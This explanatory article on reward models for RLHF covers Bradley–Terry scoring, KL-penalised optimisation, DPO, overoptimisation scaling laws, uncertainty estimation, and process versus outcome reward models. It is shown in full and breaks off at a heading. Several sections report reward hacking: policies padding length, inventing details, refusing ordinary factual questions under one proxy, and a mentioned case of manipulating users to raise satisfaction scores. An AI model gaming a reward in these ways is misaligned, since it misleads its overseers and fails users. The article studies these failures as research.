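# Process supervision and uncertainty estimation in reward models for preference-trained language models

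## What is a reward model, and how does it go wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how good a human judge would find the response. Developers use one because training a language model requires far more judgements than people can supply. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and its scores then replace their judgements in training the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three processes: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the language model against the reward model. The language model that writes the responses is called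 the policy.

A reward model learns from a finite number of fallible judgements, so some of its scores are wrong. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. When these mistakes let the score rise without the responses improving, researchers call it reward hacking. Two widely studied remedies are process supervision, in which people or programs judge every step of a response instead of only its result, and uncertainty estimation, which adds to each score a measure of its reliability.

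### From comparisons to scores

Annotators usually see one prompt with two responses and mark the better one. They could instead score each response outright, but Casper and colleagues note that this takes more mental effort and that people calibrate such scores poorly. To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a reward r and puts the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B at

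P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the gap at 1 and the prediction at 73%.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and adjust the weights to make the loss

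−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

as small as possible over all the comparisons. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31, the same gap in the wrong direction 1.31, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction 3.05, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training commonly makes a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

Because of the free constant, a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant may differ between prompts, and a response that scores 7 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 3 on another. Any claim about the uncertainty of this kind of reward model must therefore be about the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt.

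### Two ways of using the score

The simpler use needs no further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The other use is reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without a brake this can ruin the text, and Casper and colleagues cite early experiments in which language models drifted into nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and maximise

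average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy π's own responses, of the logarithm of the probability π gives a response divided by the probability the old policy gave it. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

This objective has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised form of reinforcement learning:

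π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

The best policy is the old one with the probability of each response y to the prompt x reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1, and by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, when β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, then at β = 0.1 that response becomes about 150 times as probable, relative to the others, as it should be.

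In best-of-N sampling, N replaces β as the measure of optimization pressure. The KL distance from the starting policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 4.5 for N = 256.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model by running the solution above backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

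r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for responses that training has made more probable. The leftover term is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible responses, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy itself until these rewards predict the annotators' choices.

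Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, which gives a predicted preference of only 53%. To reach 73%, training has to raise the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens (word-pieces), that is a shift of about 5% per token.

### Where the errors come from

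Some reward model errors come from the labels. In three large projects that Casper and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers on 63% to 77% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from haste and inattention, which more labels can average out. Other mistakes are systematic. In one study that they cite, evaluators of model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, and people tend to favour answers that sound confident. A comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Casper and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two types of response. Annotators always recognise the first as worth 1, but they recognise the second as worth 10 in only 40% of cases and judge it worthless in the rest. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will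 prefer it.

Too little data can make a reward model unreliable even when the labels are right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, returns diminish fast. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best quality attainable by optimising against them grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, raising the gain by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest of their three reward models, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

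More data of the same kind does not help with responses that are unlike any in the training set. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Such responses would be rare if nobody optimised against the score, but the region where the reward model is inaccurate is, in the words of Casper and colleagues, "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

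Long responses add another difficulty, most clearly in outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. Lambert explains that developers copy the one label, correct or incorrect, onto every token of the solution. If a twelve-step solution has a mistake in step seven, all twelve steps receive the label "incorrect", including the six sound ones before the mistake. A solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out receives "correct" throughout. Over many solutions, a reward model can still learn which steps tend to go with failure, but only indirectly.

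*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the credit assignment problem, the problem of attributing an outcome to particular earlier actions. According to the paper, one advantage of reward modelling is that the user only has to evaluate outcomes and can leave the attribution to the learning algorithm. With process supervision, the people who write the labels do part of the attribution themselves.

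### What optimisation does with the errors

Not every error does harm under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case: if the score is too high by the same constant everywhere, best-of-N picks exactly the responses that a perfect score would pick. Gao and colleagues work out what happens with random noise. Let the score equal the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected true quality still rises with the score, at the rate

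Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When quality and error have equal variances, half of every extra point of score is a real gain in quality, so optimisation is inefficient but never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if the errors grow in the direction that optimisation moves the policy, as in the length example.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how response quality falls when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human labels for the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of them to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept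 rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Their models, from the GPT-3 generation, are long out of date, but later studies still follow the design.

With d for the square root of the KL distance, and constants a and b that differ between the two methods and between proxies, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

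The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the curve fell more gently. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. The KL penalty acted like stopping early, in that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Since the gold model was itself a reward model, the experiment left out any gap between the labels and what people want.

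Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Experiments from 2026 confirm the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but show a fall in the gold score less consistently. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on top of small open language models and used the average of two stronger reward models as the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they picked two proxies, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, that each chose the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the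 gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run, that share was only 7% at step 50. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

The policies developed different faults depending on the proxy. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, but the same models had already done so in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning. The Llama proxy did clearer damage. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look the answer up, and the Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The two proxies were equally accurate on held-out pairs yet led to nearly opposite faults, so that accuracy figure is a poor guide to which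 faults optimisation will produce.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, using a weaker language model as the proxy to check each response against a written list of criteria. A stronger model served as the gold judge on a separate benchmark. The gold score rose to a peak of 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The proxy had not been trained on preferences, so the result supports the general pattern more than it supports the 2022 formulas. Whether quality declines or merely stops improving seems to depend on the setting, but in all these runs a growing part of the proxy score did not reflect better quality.

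### Which error each remedy addresses

One established remedy is to retrain the reward model on judgements of the policy's latest responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, though the gains shrink with each round.

Step labels address the problem of giving a long response only one verdict. They show where the error is, so the six sound steps in the twelve-step solution keep their credit. They do little about biased annotators, who can misjudge a step as easily as a whole answer. Uncertainty estimates flag scores that rest on too little data or concern unfamiliar responses. A developer can then lower those rewards or ask for more labels, but the estimates don't correct the scores themselves. They also don't protect against a bias that most annotators share, because the data then strongly support the wrong score.

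In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed uncertainty estimates among the remedies for problems with reward models. The estimates could help choose the cases on which to ask for human feedback, and could signal when to fall back on cautious behaviour or a human because an input is unlike anything in the training data. They proposed these estimates for scarce feedback, shifts in the kind of input, and the gap between the reward and the resulting behaviour. For reward hacking, they proposed other measures instead, such as continuing feedback during training and deliberately searching for weaknesses in the reward model. Using uncertainty against reward hacking goes beyond their case and needs its own evidence.

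Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about the underlying problem. They separate tractable problems from fundamental ones, which no form of RLHF could overcome. They classify as fundamental both the tendency of reward models to generalise badly from correct labels and the reward hacking that follows from optimising an imperfect score. They give process supervision and uncertainty a short paragraph each, as possible improvements rather than solutions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of problems, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions.

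### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, traces it to the limited amount of human feedback, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from people disagreeing or choosing at random when they make judgements, so more data can't remove it.

A reward model's Bradley–Terry probability can be 50% either because annotators disagree or because the model lacks relevant training data. If annotators split evenly between two jokes, a thousand more labels would leave the probability at 50%. If the comparison is between two proofs from a branch of mathematics missing from the training data, and experts would all choose the same proof, enough labels would move the probability close to 0% or 100%. Because the probability is the same in both cases, epistemic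 uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce, has to be estimated separately. One common method is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these differences weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better for both, but they can rank two models in opposite orders.

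Two reward models score the same ten solutions to mathematics problems, seven of which are correct. Model A gives five solutions a 0.9 chance of being correct, and all five are. It gives the other five a 0.6 chance, and two are correct. The gaps between predicted chance and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so its ECE is 0.15. Its Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.145. Model B gives every solution a 0.7 chance. This matches the fraction that are correct, so Model B is perfectly calibrated on these ten, with an ECE of 0. But its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, and its scores can't help choose between solutions because they are all the same.

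Both measures describe only the data used to compute them. Optimisation moves the policy towards inputs outside the training distribution, and Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that handling such inputs reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

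## Does judging each step give a better reward model than judging the final answer?

In mathematics, reward models trained on careful judgements of each step usually pick correct solutions more often than those trained on final answers. The most recent controlled comparison across other subjects found no such advantage. Theoretical results also differ. One proof shows that outcome labels are almost as useful as step labels, while another shows that beyond a certain depth of reasoning, almost nothing about the early steps can be learned from outcomes.

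### What each model learns to predict

An outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) can have the same architecture and take the same solutions as input, differing only in their training labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both to output a probability after every step. The ORM's label at every step is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. The PRM's label is 1 as long as a human annotator has found no mistake, and 0 from the first mistake on.

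Both kinds of training minimise the binary cross-entropy. With p for the predicted probability after a step and y for the label, each step costs

−[ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ],

and the loss for a solution is the average over its steps. PRM training usually ignores everything after the first wrong step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, connect this habit with a common assumption that once one step is wrong, all later steps are wrong too. Their own ORM makes a single prediction for the whole solution.

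Take a small problem: 16 out of every 64 pupils cycle to a school of 200, so how many cycle? A policy writes:

1. The share of cyclists is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 on top against the 6 below leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter of 200 is 50.

Striking out matching digits is not a valid operation and gives the right fraction here only by coincidence. The outcome labels are 1, 1 and 1 because the final answer is right. The process labels are 1 and 0, and training does not use step 3. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 after the three steps, so it already scores step 2 low. Its loss is (0.11 + 1.20 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.74 under outcome labels and (0.11 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.23 under process labels. Training on outcome labels pushes the 0.3 up, while training on process labels pushes it down.

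An ORM can still learn to give the trick of striking out digits a low score, because in other solutions it usually leads to a wrong answer (16/65 is not 1/5). But unlike a PRM's score, an ORM's score after a step estimates the success probability, the chance that the policy will reach the correct answer from there. A flawless first step on a very hard problem should get a score near 1 from a PRM and perhaps 0.1 from an ORM.

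### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N sampling needs one number per solution. For an ORM this is simple: Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use the prediction at the solution's last token. A PRM produces a list of scores, and the developer has to choose how to combine them. The choice can reverse a ranking, as four invented solutions show:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
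|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Thirty steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ten steps at 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Nine steps at 0.98, a middle one at 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The product has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But small doubts at each step lower the product, and Lightman and colleagues note a slight bias against solutions with many steps. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so it isn't affected by length, but it also doesn't distinguish one doubtful step from five. With the average, good steps can offset a bad one, so the solution with an almost certain mistake beats the one with ten fairly safe steps. Using the last step alone makes sense if the PRM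 was trained to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, as Uesato and colleagues' was, because the last score should then cover the whole solution.

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argues against adding up step scores. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct, contains 99 correct steps on average but has a 37% chance of being correct throughout. In a small test on 50 solutions written by a language model, 16% had an average step score of at least 0.80 but ended in a wrong answer.

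In published experiments, the choice of rule has mattered less than the table suggests. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Lee and colleagues compared all four rules and found marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. Current practice depends on the type of score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output arbitrary real numbers, whose product would not be a probability.

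### Grade-school problems: little difference in the answers

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step with wrong content or one that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The team discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

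The ORM had far more data, with 96 sampled solutions for each training problem, because checking a whole-number answer against a reference takes almost no effort. The team had so few step labels that they started the PRM from the ORM's trained weights and gave it some extra training on steps. This overlap in training must have brought the two results closer together.

For the test, a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions generated 96 solutions to each problem. For each distinct final answer, the team added up the reward model's probabilities for the solutions that reached it. They chose the answer with the largest total and kept its highest-scoring solution. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often solutions with a correct answer contained a reasoning mistake.

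| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The lower end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper end counts mistakes that either rater found. Raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each system, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. In this experiment, using a reward model made a large difference, but the choice of labels to train it on made hardly any.

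The labels mattered more for a policy that was given only five example solutions, in its prompt, and was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. With majority voting, its final-answer error was 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of the policy trained on human solutions. But 19.8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and the share was still 12.4% when an ORM chose among its solutions. One faulty solution reached the right number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

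Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions on the human-labelled validation steps agreed more often with the step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained to predict (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and checking the solution against it. This would explain why the ORM reduced reasoning errors even among solutions that all had the correct answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

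Both reward models were also useful as measures of confidence. When the system with the PRM declined to answer the 30% of problems whose chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Competition problems: a clear gap

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of mathematics competition problems, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative, or neutral if it was valid but ambiguous or unhelpful. They saw the correct final answer but, unlike the DeepMind annotators, no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one way of solving the problem. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

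The team chose most of those solutions because they reached a wrong answer but the current PRM scored them highly. After each round of labelling, the team retrained the PRM on the new labels. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in every such solution, so labels on these solutions were more informative. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step, which means step labels and an outcome label give the same information about a correct solution. Both also show that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where it is.

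Each reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out of training. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the accuracy gap between it and the PRM widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more solutions, because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it scored too highly. This is a mild form of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on these problems.

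The comparison was not a fair one, as Lightman and colleagues say themselves. The ORM had learned from ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, and the PRM from a smaller set chosen to be difficult. Checking only final answers also gives a positive label to solutions like the one with the cancelled digits. To separate these effects they ran a second experiment with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and let the large PRM take the annotators' place. Every small reward model saw the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, with one of three kinds of label:

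- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first wrong one
- one verdict per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer.

At every dataset size, small models trained on step labels chose best among 500 solutions, followed by those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts and then those trained on the answer check. The gap between the last two reflects solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer check accepts. The large PRM produced both the step labels and the whole-solution verdicts, so the gap between those shows how much it helps to know where the mistake is. Labelling convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones made the step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The large PRM's own errors are a weakness of this comparison. It tended to accept steps,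 so the team counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

For a test on unfamiliar problems, the team used recent exams published after the models' pretraining data had been collected, with 100 sampled solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
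| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on all four sets of questions. The ORM scored below majority voting on the three AP exams, and it beat majority voting overall only because of the AMC competition questions. The samples are small, but in these tests the ORM did worse than the PRM on unfamiliar questions.

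### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the amount of step data. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues' dataset. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. With more step labels, the PRM outperformed outcome supervision.

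Problem difficulty probably contributed as well. Most sampled solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so an ORM learns very little from one more failed solution, whereas the location of the mistake is still informative. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap on MATH appeared at every difficulty level.

The studies also selected and graded answers differently. Uesato and colleagues pooled the scores of all solutions with the same answer, which dilutes the effect of a single overrated solution. Lightman and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring solution, so one large scoring error could decide the result. They also graded only final answers, so their 78.2% may include correct answers with faulty reasoning, which the DeepMind raters checked for.

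Both experiments are now outdated as measures of ability. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. A majority vote was correct on 93.8% of GSM8K problems and 80.1% of MATH problems, while at least one of the eight solutions was correct on 97.2% and 89.0%. Even a perfect reward model choosing among these solutions could therefore improve on the vote by only 3.4 points on GSM8K and 8.9 on MATH, which is too little to tell good reward models apart. Researchers now often test PRMs on ProcessBench instead, where the task is to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

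### How much can outcomes reveal in principle?

An ORM might fall behind because outcome labels lack the information, or because training fails to extract it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They model a solution as a sequence of H steps, each taken in some state and each earning a reward, and assume that outcome labels reveal only the total. Their method fits a reward for every step by least squares so that the fitted rewards add up to the observed totals. They then bound the error in the average reward that the fitted model predicts for a new policy. Up to a constant, the error is at most

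H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of solutions, M the number of candidate reward models and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same state. A fitted model might overrate a step before that state and underrate a later one by the same amount, leaving the solution's total correct. But if other solutions reach the state by another route, or continue from it differently, they contain only one of the two errors, which then shows up in their totals. Under this bound, the data needed for a fixed accuracy grow with the cube of the number of steps. That growth is substantial, but earlier analyses had suggested it could be exponential. In this sense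 outcome data are statistically almost as good as step data, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The true reward must be among the candidates, and rewards must add up over steps, whereas one invalid step can make an entire proof wrong. Different solutions must also pass through common states. When a language model writes token by token, the state is the whole text so far, so once two solutions differ, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, that ratio is about a million. The theorem also concerns average rewards, so it does not guarantee accurate scores for individual steps, which a PRM is meant to provide.

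They also prove a result for developers who can sample continuations from any point, which is how many automatic step labels are made. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the expected final reward under some fixed policy. Rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best policy as the true reward, but rewarding it by the expected final reward itself can lead to a worse policy.

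Emadi comes to a gloomier conclusion about long chains. The argument ignores wording and follows only the content of the reasoning, such as which claims the solution has established so far. Later steps blur the effect of an early one, because a sound start can still go wrong and a bad start can recover. Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step that can survive one further step. If every later step had a 5% chance of turning a sound solution unsound or the reverse, η would be 0.81, and after 20 steps only 1.5% of the difference would be left. Telling the two cases apart from final outcomes alone, with a total error of at most ε, requires at least

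n = (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

outcomes, where k is the number of steps still to come and Δ² the difference right after the step in question. Solving for k gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, roughly

log(n × Δ²) / log(1/η).

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and about 32 if η = 0.7. The horizon grows slowly with more data. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps.

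This does not contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, because C grows exponentially with the number of steps in Emadi's setting. Checking only some steps can still be enough. A check in the middle of a solution works like an outcome for the steps before it, so the longest stretch without a check is what matters. Even spacing keeps that stretch as short as possible when all steps blur the signal equally. A 200-step solution needs at least six checks if the horizon is 32, but one check in the middle can be enough if the horizon is 110. However, if the amount of data can grow only polynomially with the length of the solution, the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to that length.

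How this applies to actual reward models is uncertain. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains with a known η, and used language models only for smaller tests of other predictions on GSM8K, so nobody knows the horizon for a long piece of real reasoning. The bound also assumes that a model can learn whether an early step is correct only from the outcomes that follow that step. But a reward model reads the text, so if it has learned from mistakes near the end of some solutions that striking out digits is wrong, it may recognise the same mistake at the start of others. The ORM that agreed with step labels 85% of the time presumably learned in a similar way.

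### Teaching step checks with outcome labels

Fan and colleagues turned that accident into a training method. Their reward model is a language model that writes out a check of the solution, then gives a verdict on each step and, last, on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning rewards it only when its verdict on the whole solution matches the outcome label. If checking the steps carefully helps it judge the outcome, training should strengthen the checking too.

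On ProcessBench, this raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, though it was built on an older base model. The written check seems to be essential. In an experiment with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but 0.7 when it gave only the labels. Two earlier methods that extract step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning reached 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions. On problems harder than GSM8K, then, an ordinary ORM does not by itself become a good PRM.

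The method can also fail. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy in judging final answers kept rising while accuracy in judging steps peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut for guessing whether the answer was right. Better detection of mistakes also barely improved the selection of answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model picked one of eight solutions across five mathematics benchmarks, it was right 72.8% of the time before this training and 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for majority voting.

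Combining the two kinds of label can also improve accuracy. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to a PRM trained on step labels raised its average best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 72.1% to 73.4%. The paper's own method of combining the labels reached 74.4%.

### The most recent direct comparison

Lee and colleagues built discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs on the same base models. The discriminative version outputs its scores directly. The generative version produces a written verification ending in "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 10 or 16 verifications.

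The older result held in mathematics, with PRM800K as the training data. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM at choosing among 16 solutions, and the smallest ORM did worse than majority voting. The generative versions did better still, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects including law, health and history, the advantage of step labels disappeared. The discriminative ORM and PRM performed about equally, the generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM was the best overall.

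Solution length is part of the explanation. A PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will reject at least one step in 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how errors vary from step to step, that a PRM's squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. In their data, both PRMs were less accurate on longer solutions. Across subjects, though, the correlation between average length and the benefit over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and close to zero for the discriminative PRM.

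PRMs also did badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions. Lee and colleagues see these mainly as recoveries, where the policy corrects an earlier mistake, and a PRM that rejects everything after the first mistake misses the correction. But their measure counts only the final answer, so it would penalize a PRM for rejecting the solution with the cancelled digits, even though that solution's reasoning is wrong. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so some solutions with bad reasoning also reach the right answer by luck.

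The labels also differed in quality. PRM800K has human step labels, but on MMLU-Pro a language model supplied the step labels, while the outcome labels came from the answer key. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM deteriorated sharply. Their result is therefore evidence about PRMs with model-generated step labels, and does not settle how a PRM with expert step labels would do in law or medicine. They recommend a discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean step labels and an ORM for long solutions or noisy labels, preferably a generative one where the budget allows. In their tests, the generative ORM took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either discriminative model.

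## How are step labels made, and what errors do they carry?

Developers get step labels from human experts, from sampling many ways of finishing a partial solution, or from a language model that judges the solution. Experts produce the most useful labels per solution but can't label millions of them. Sampling needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct. In mathematics, labels from a language-model judge now train better error detectors than labels from sampling, and some recent methods need no step labels.

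### Two meanings of a step label

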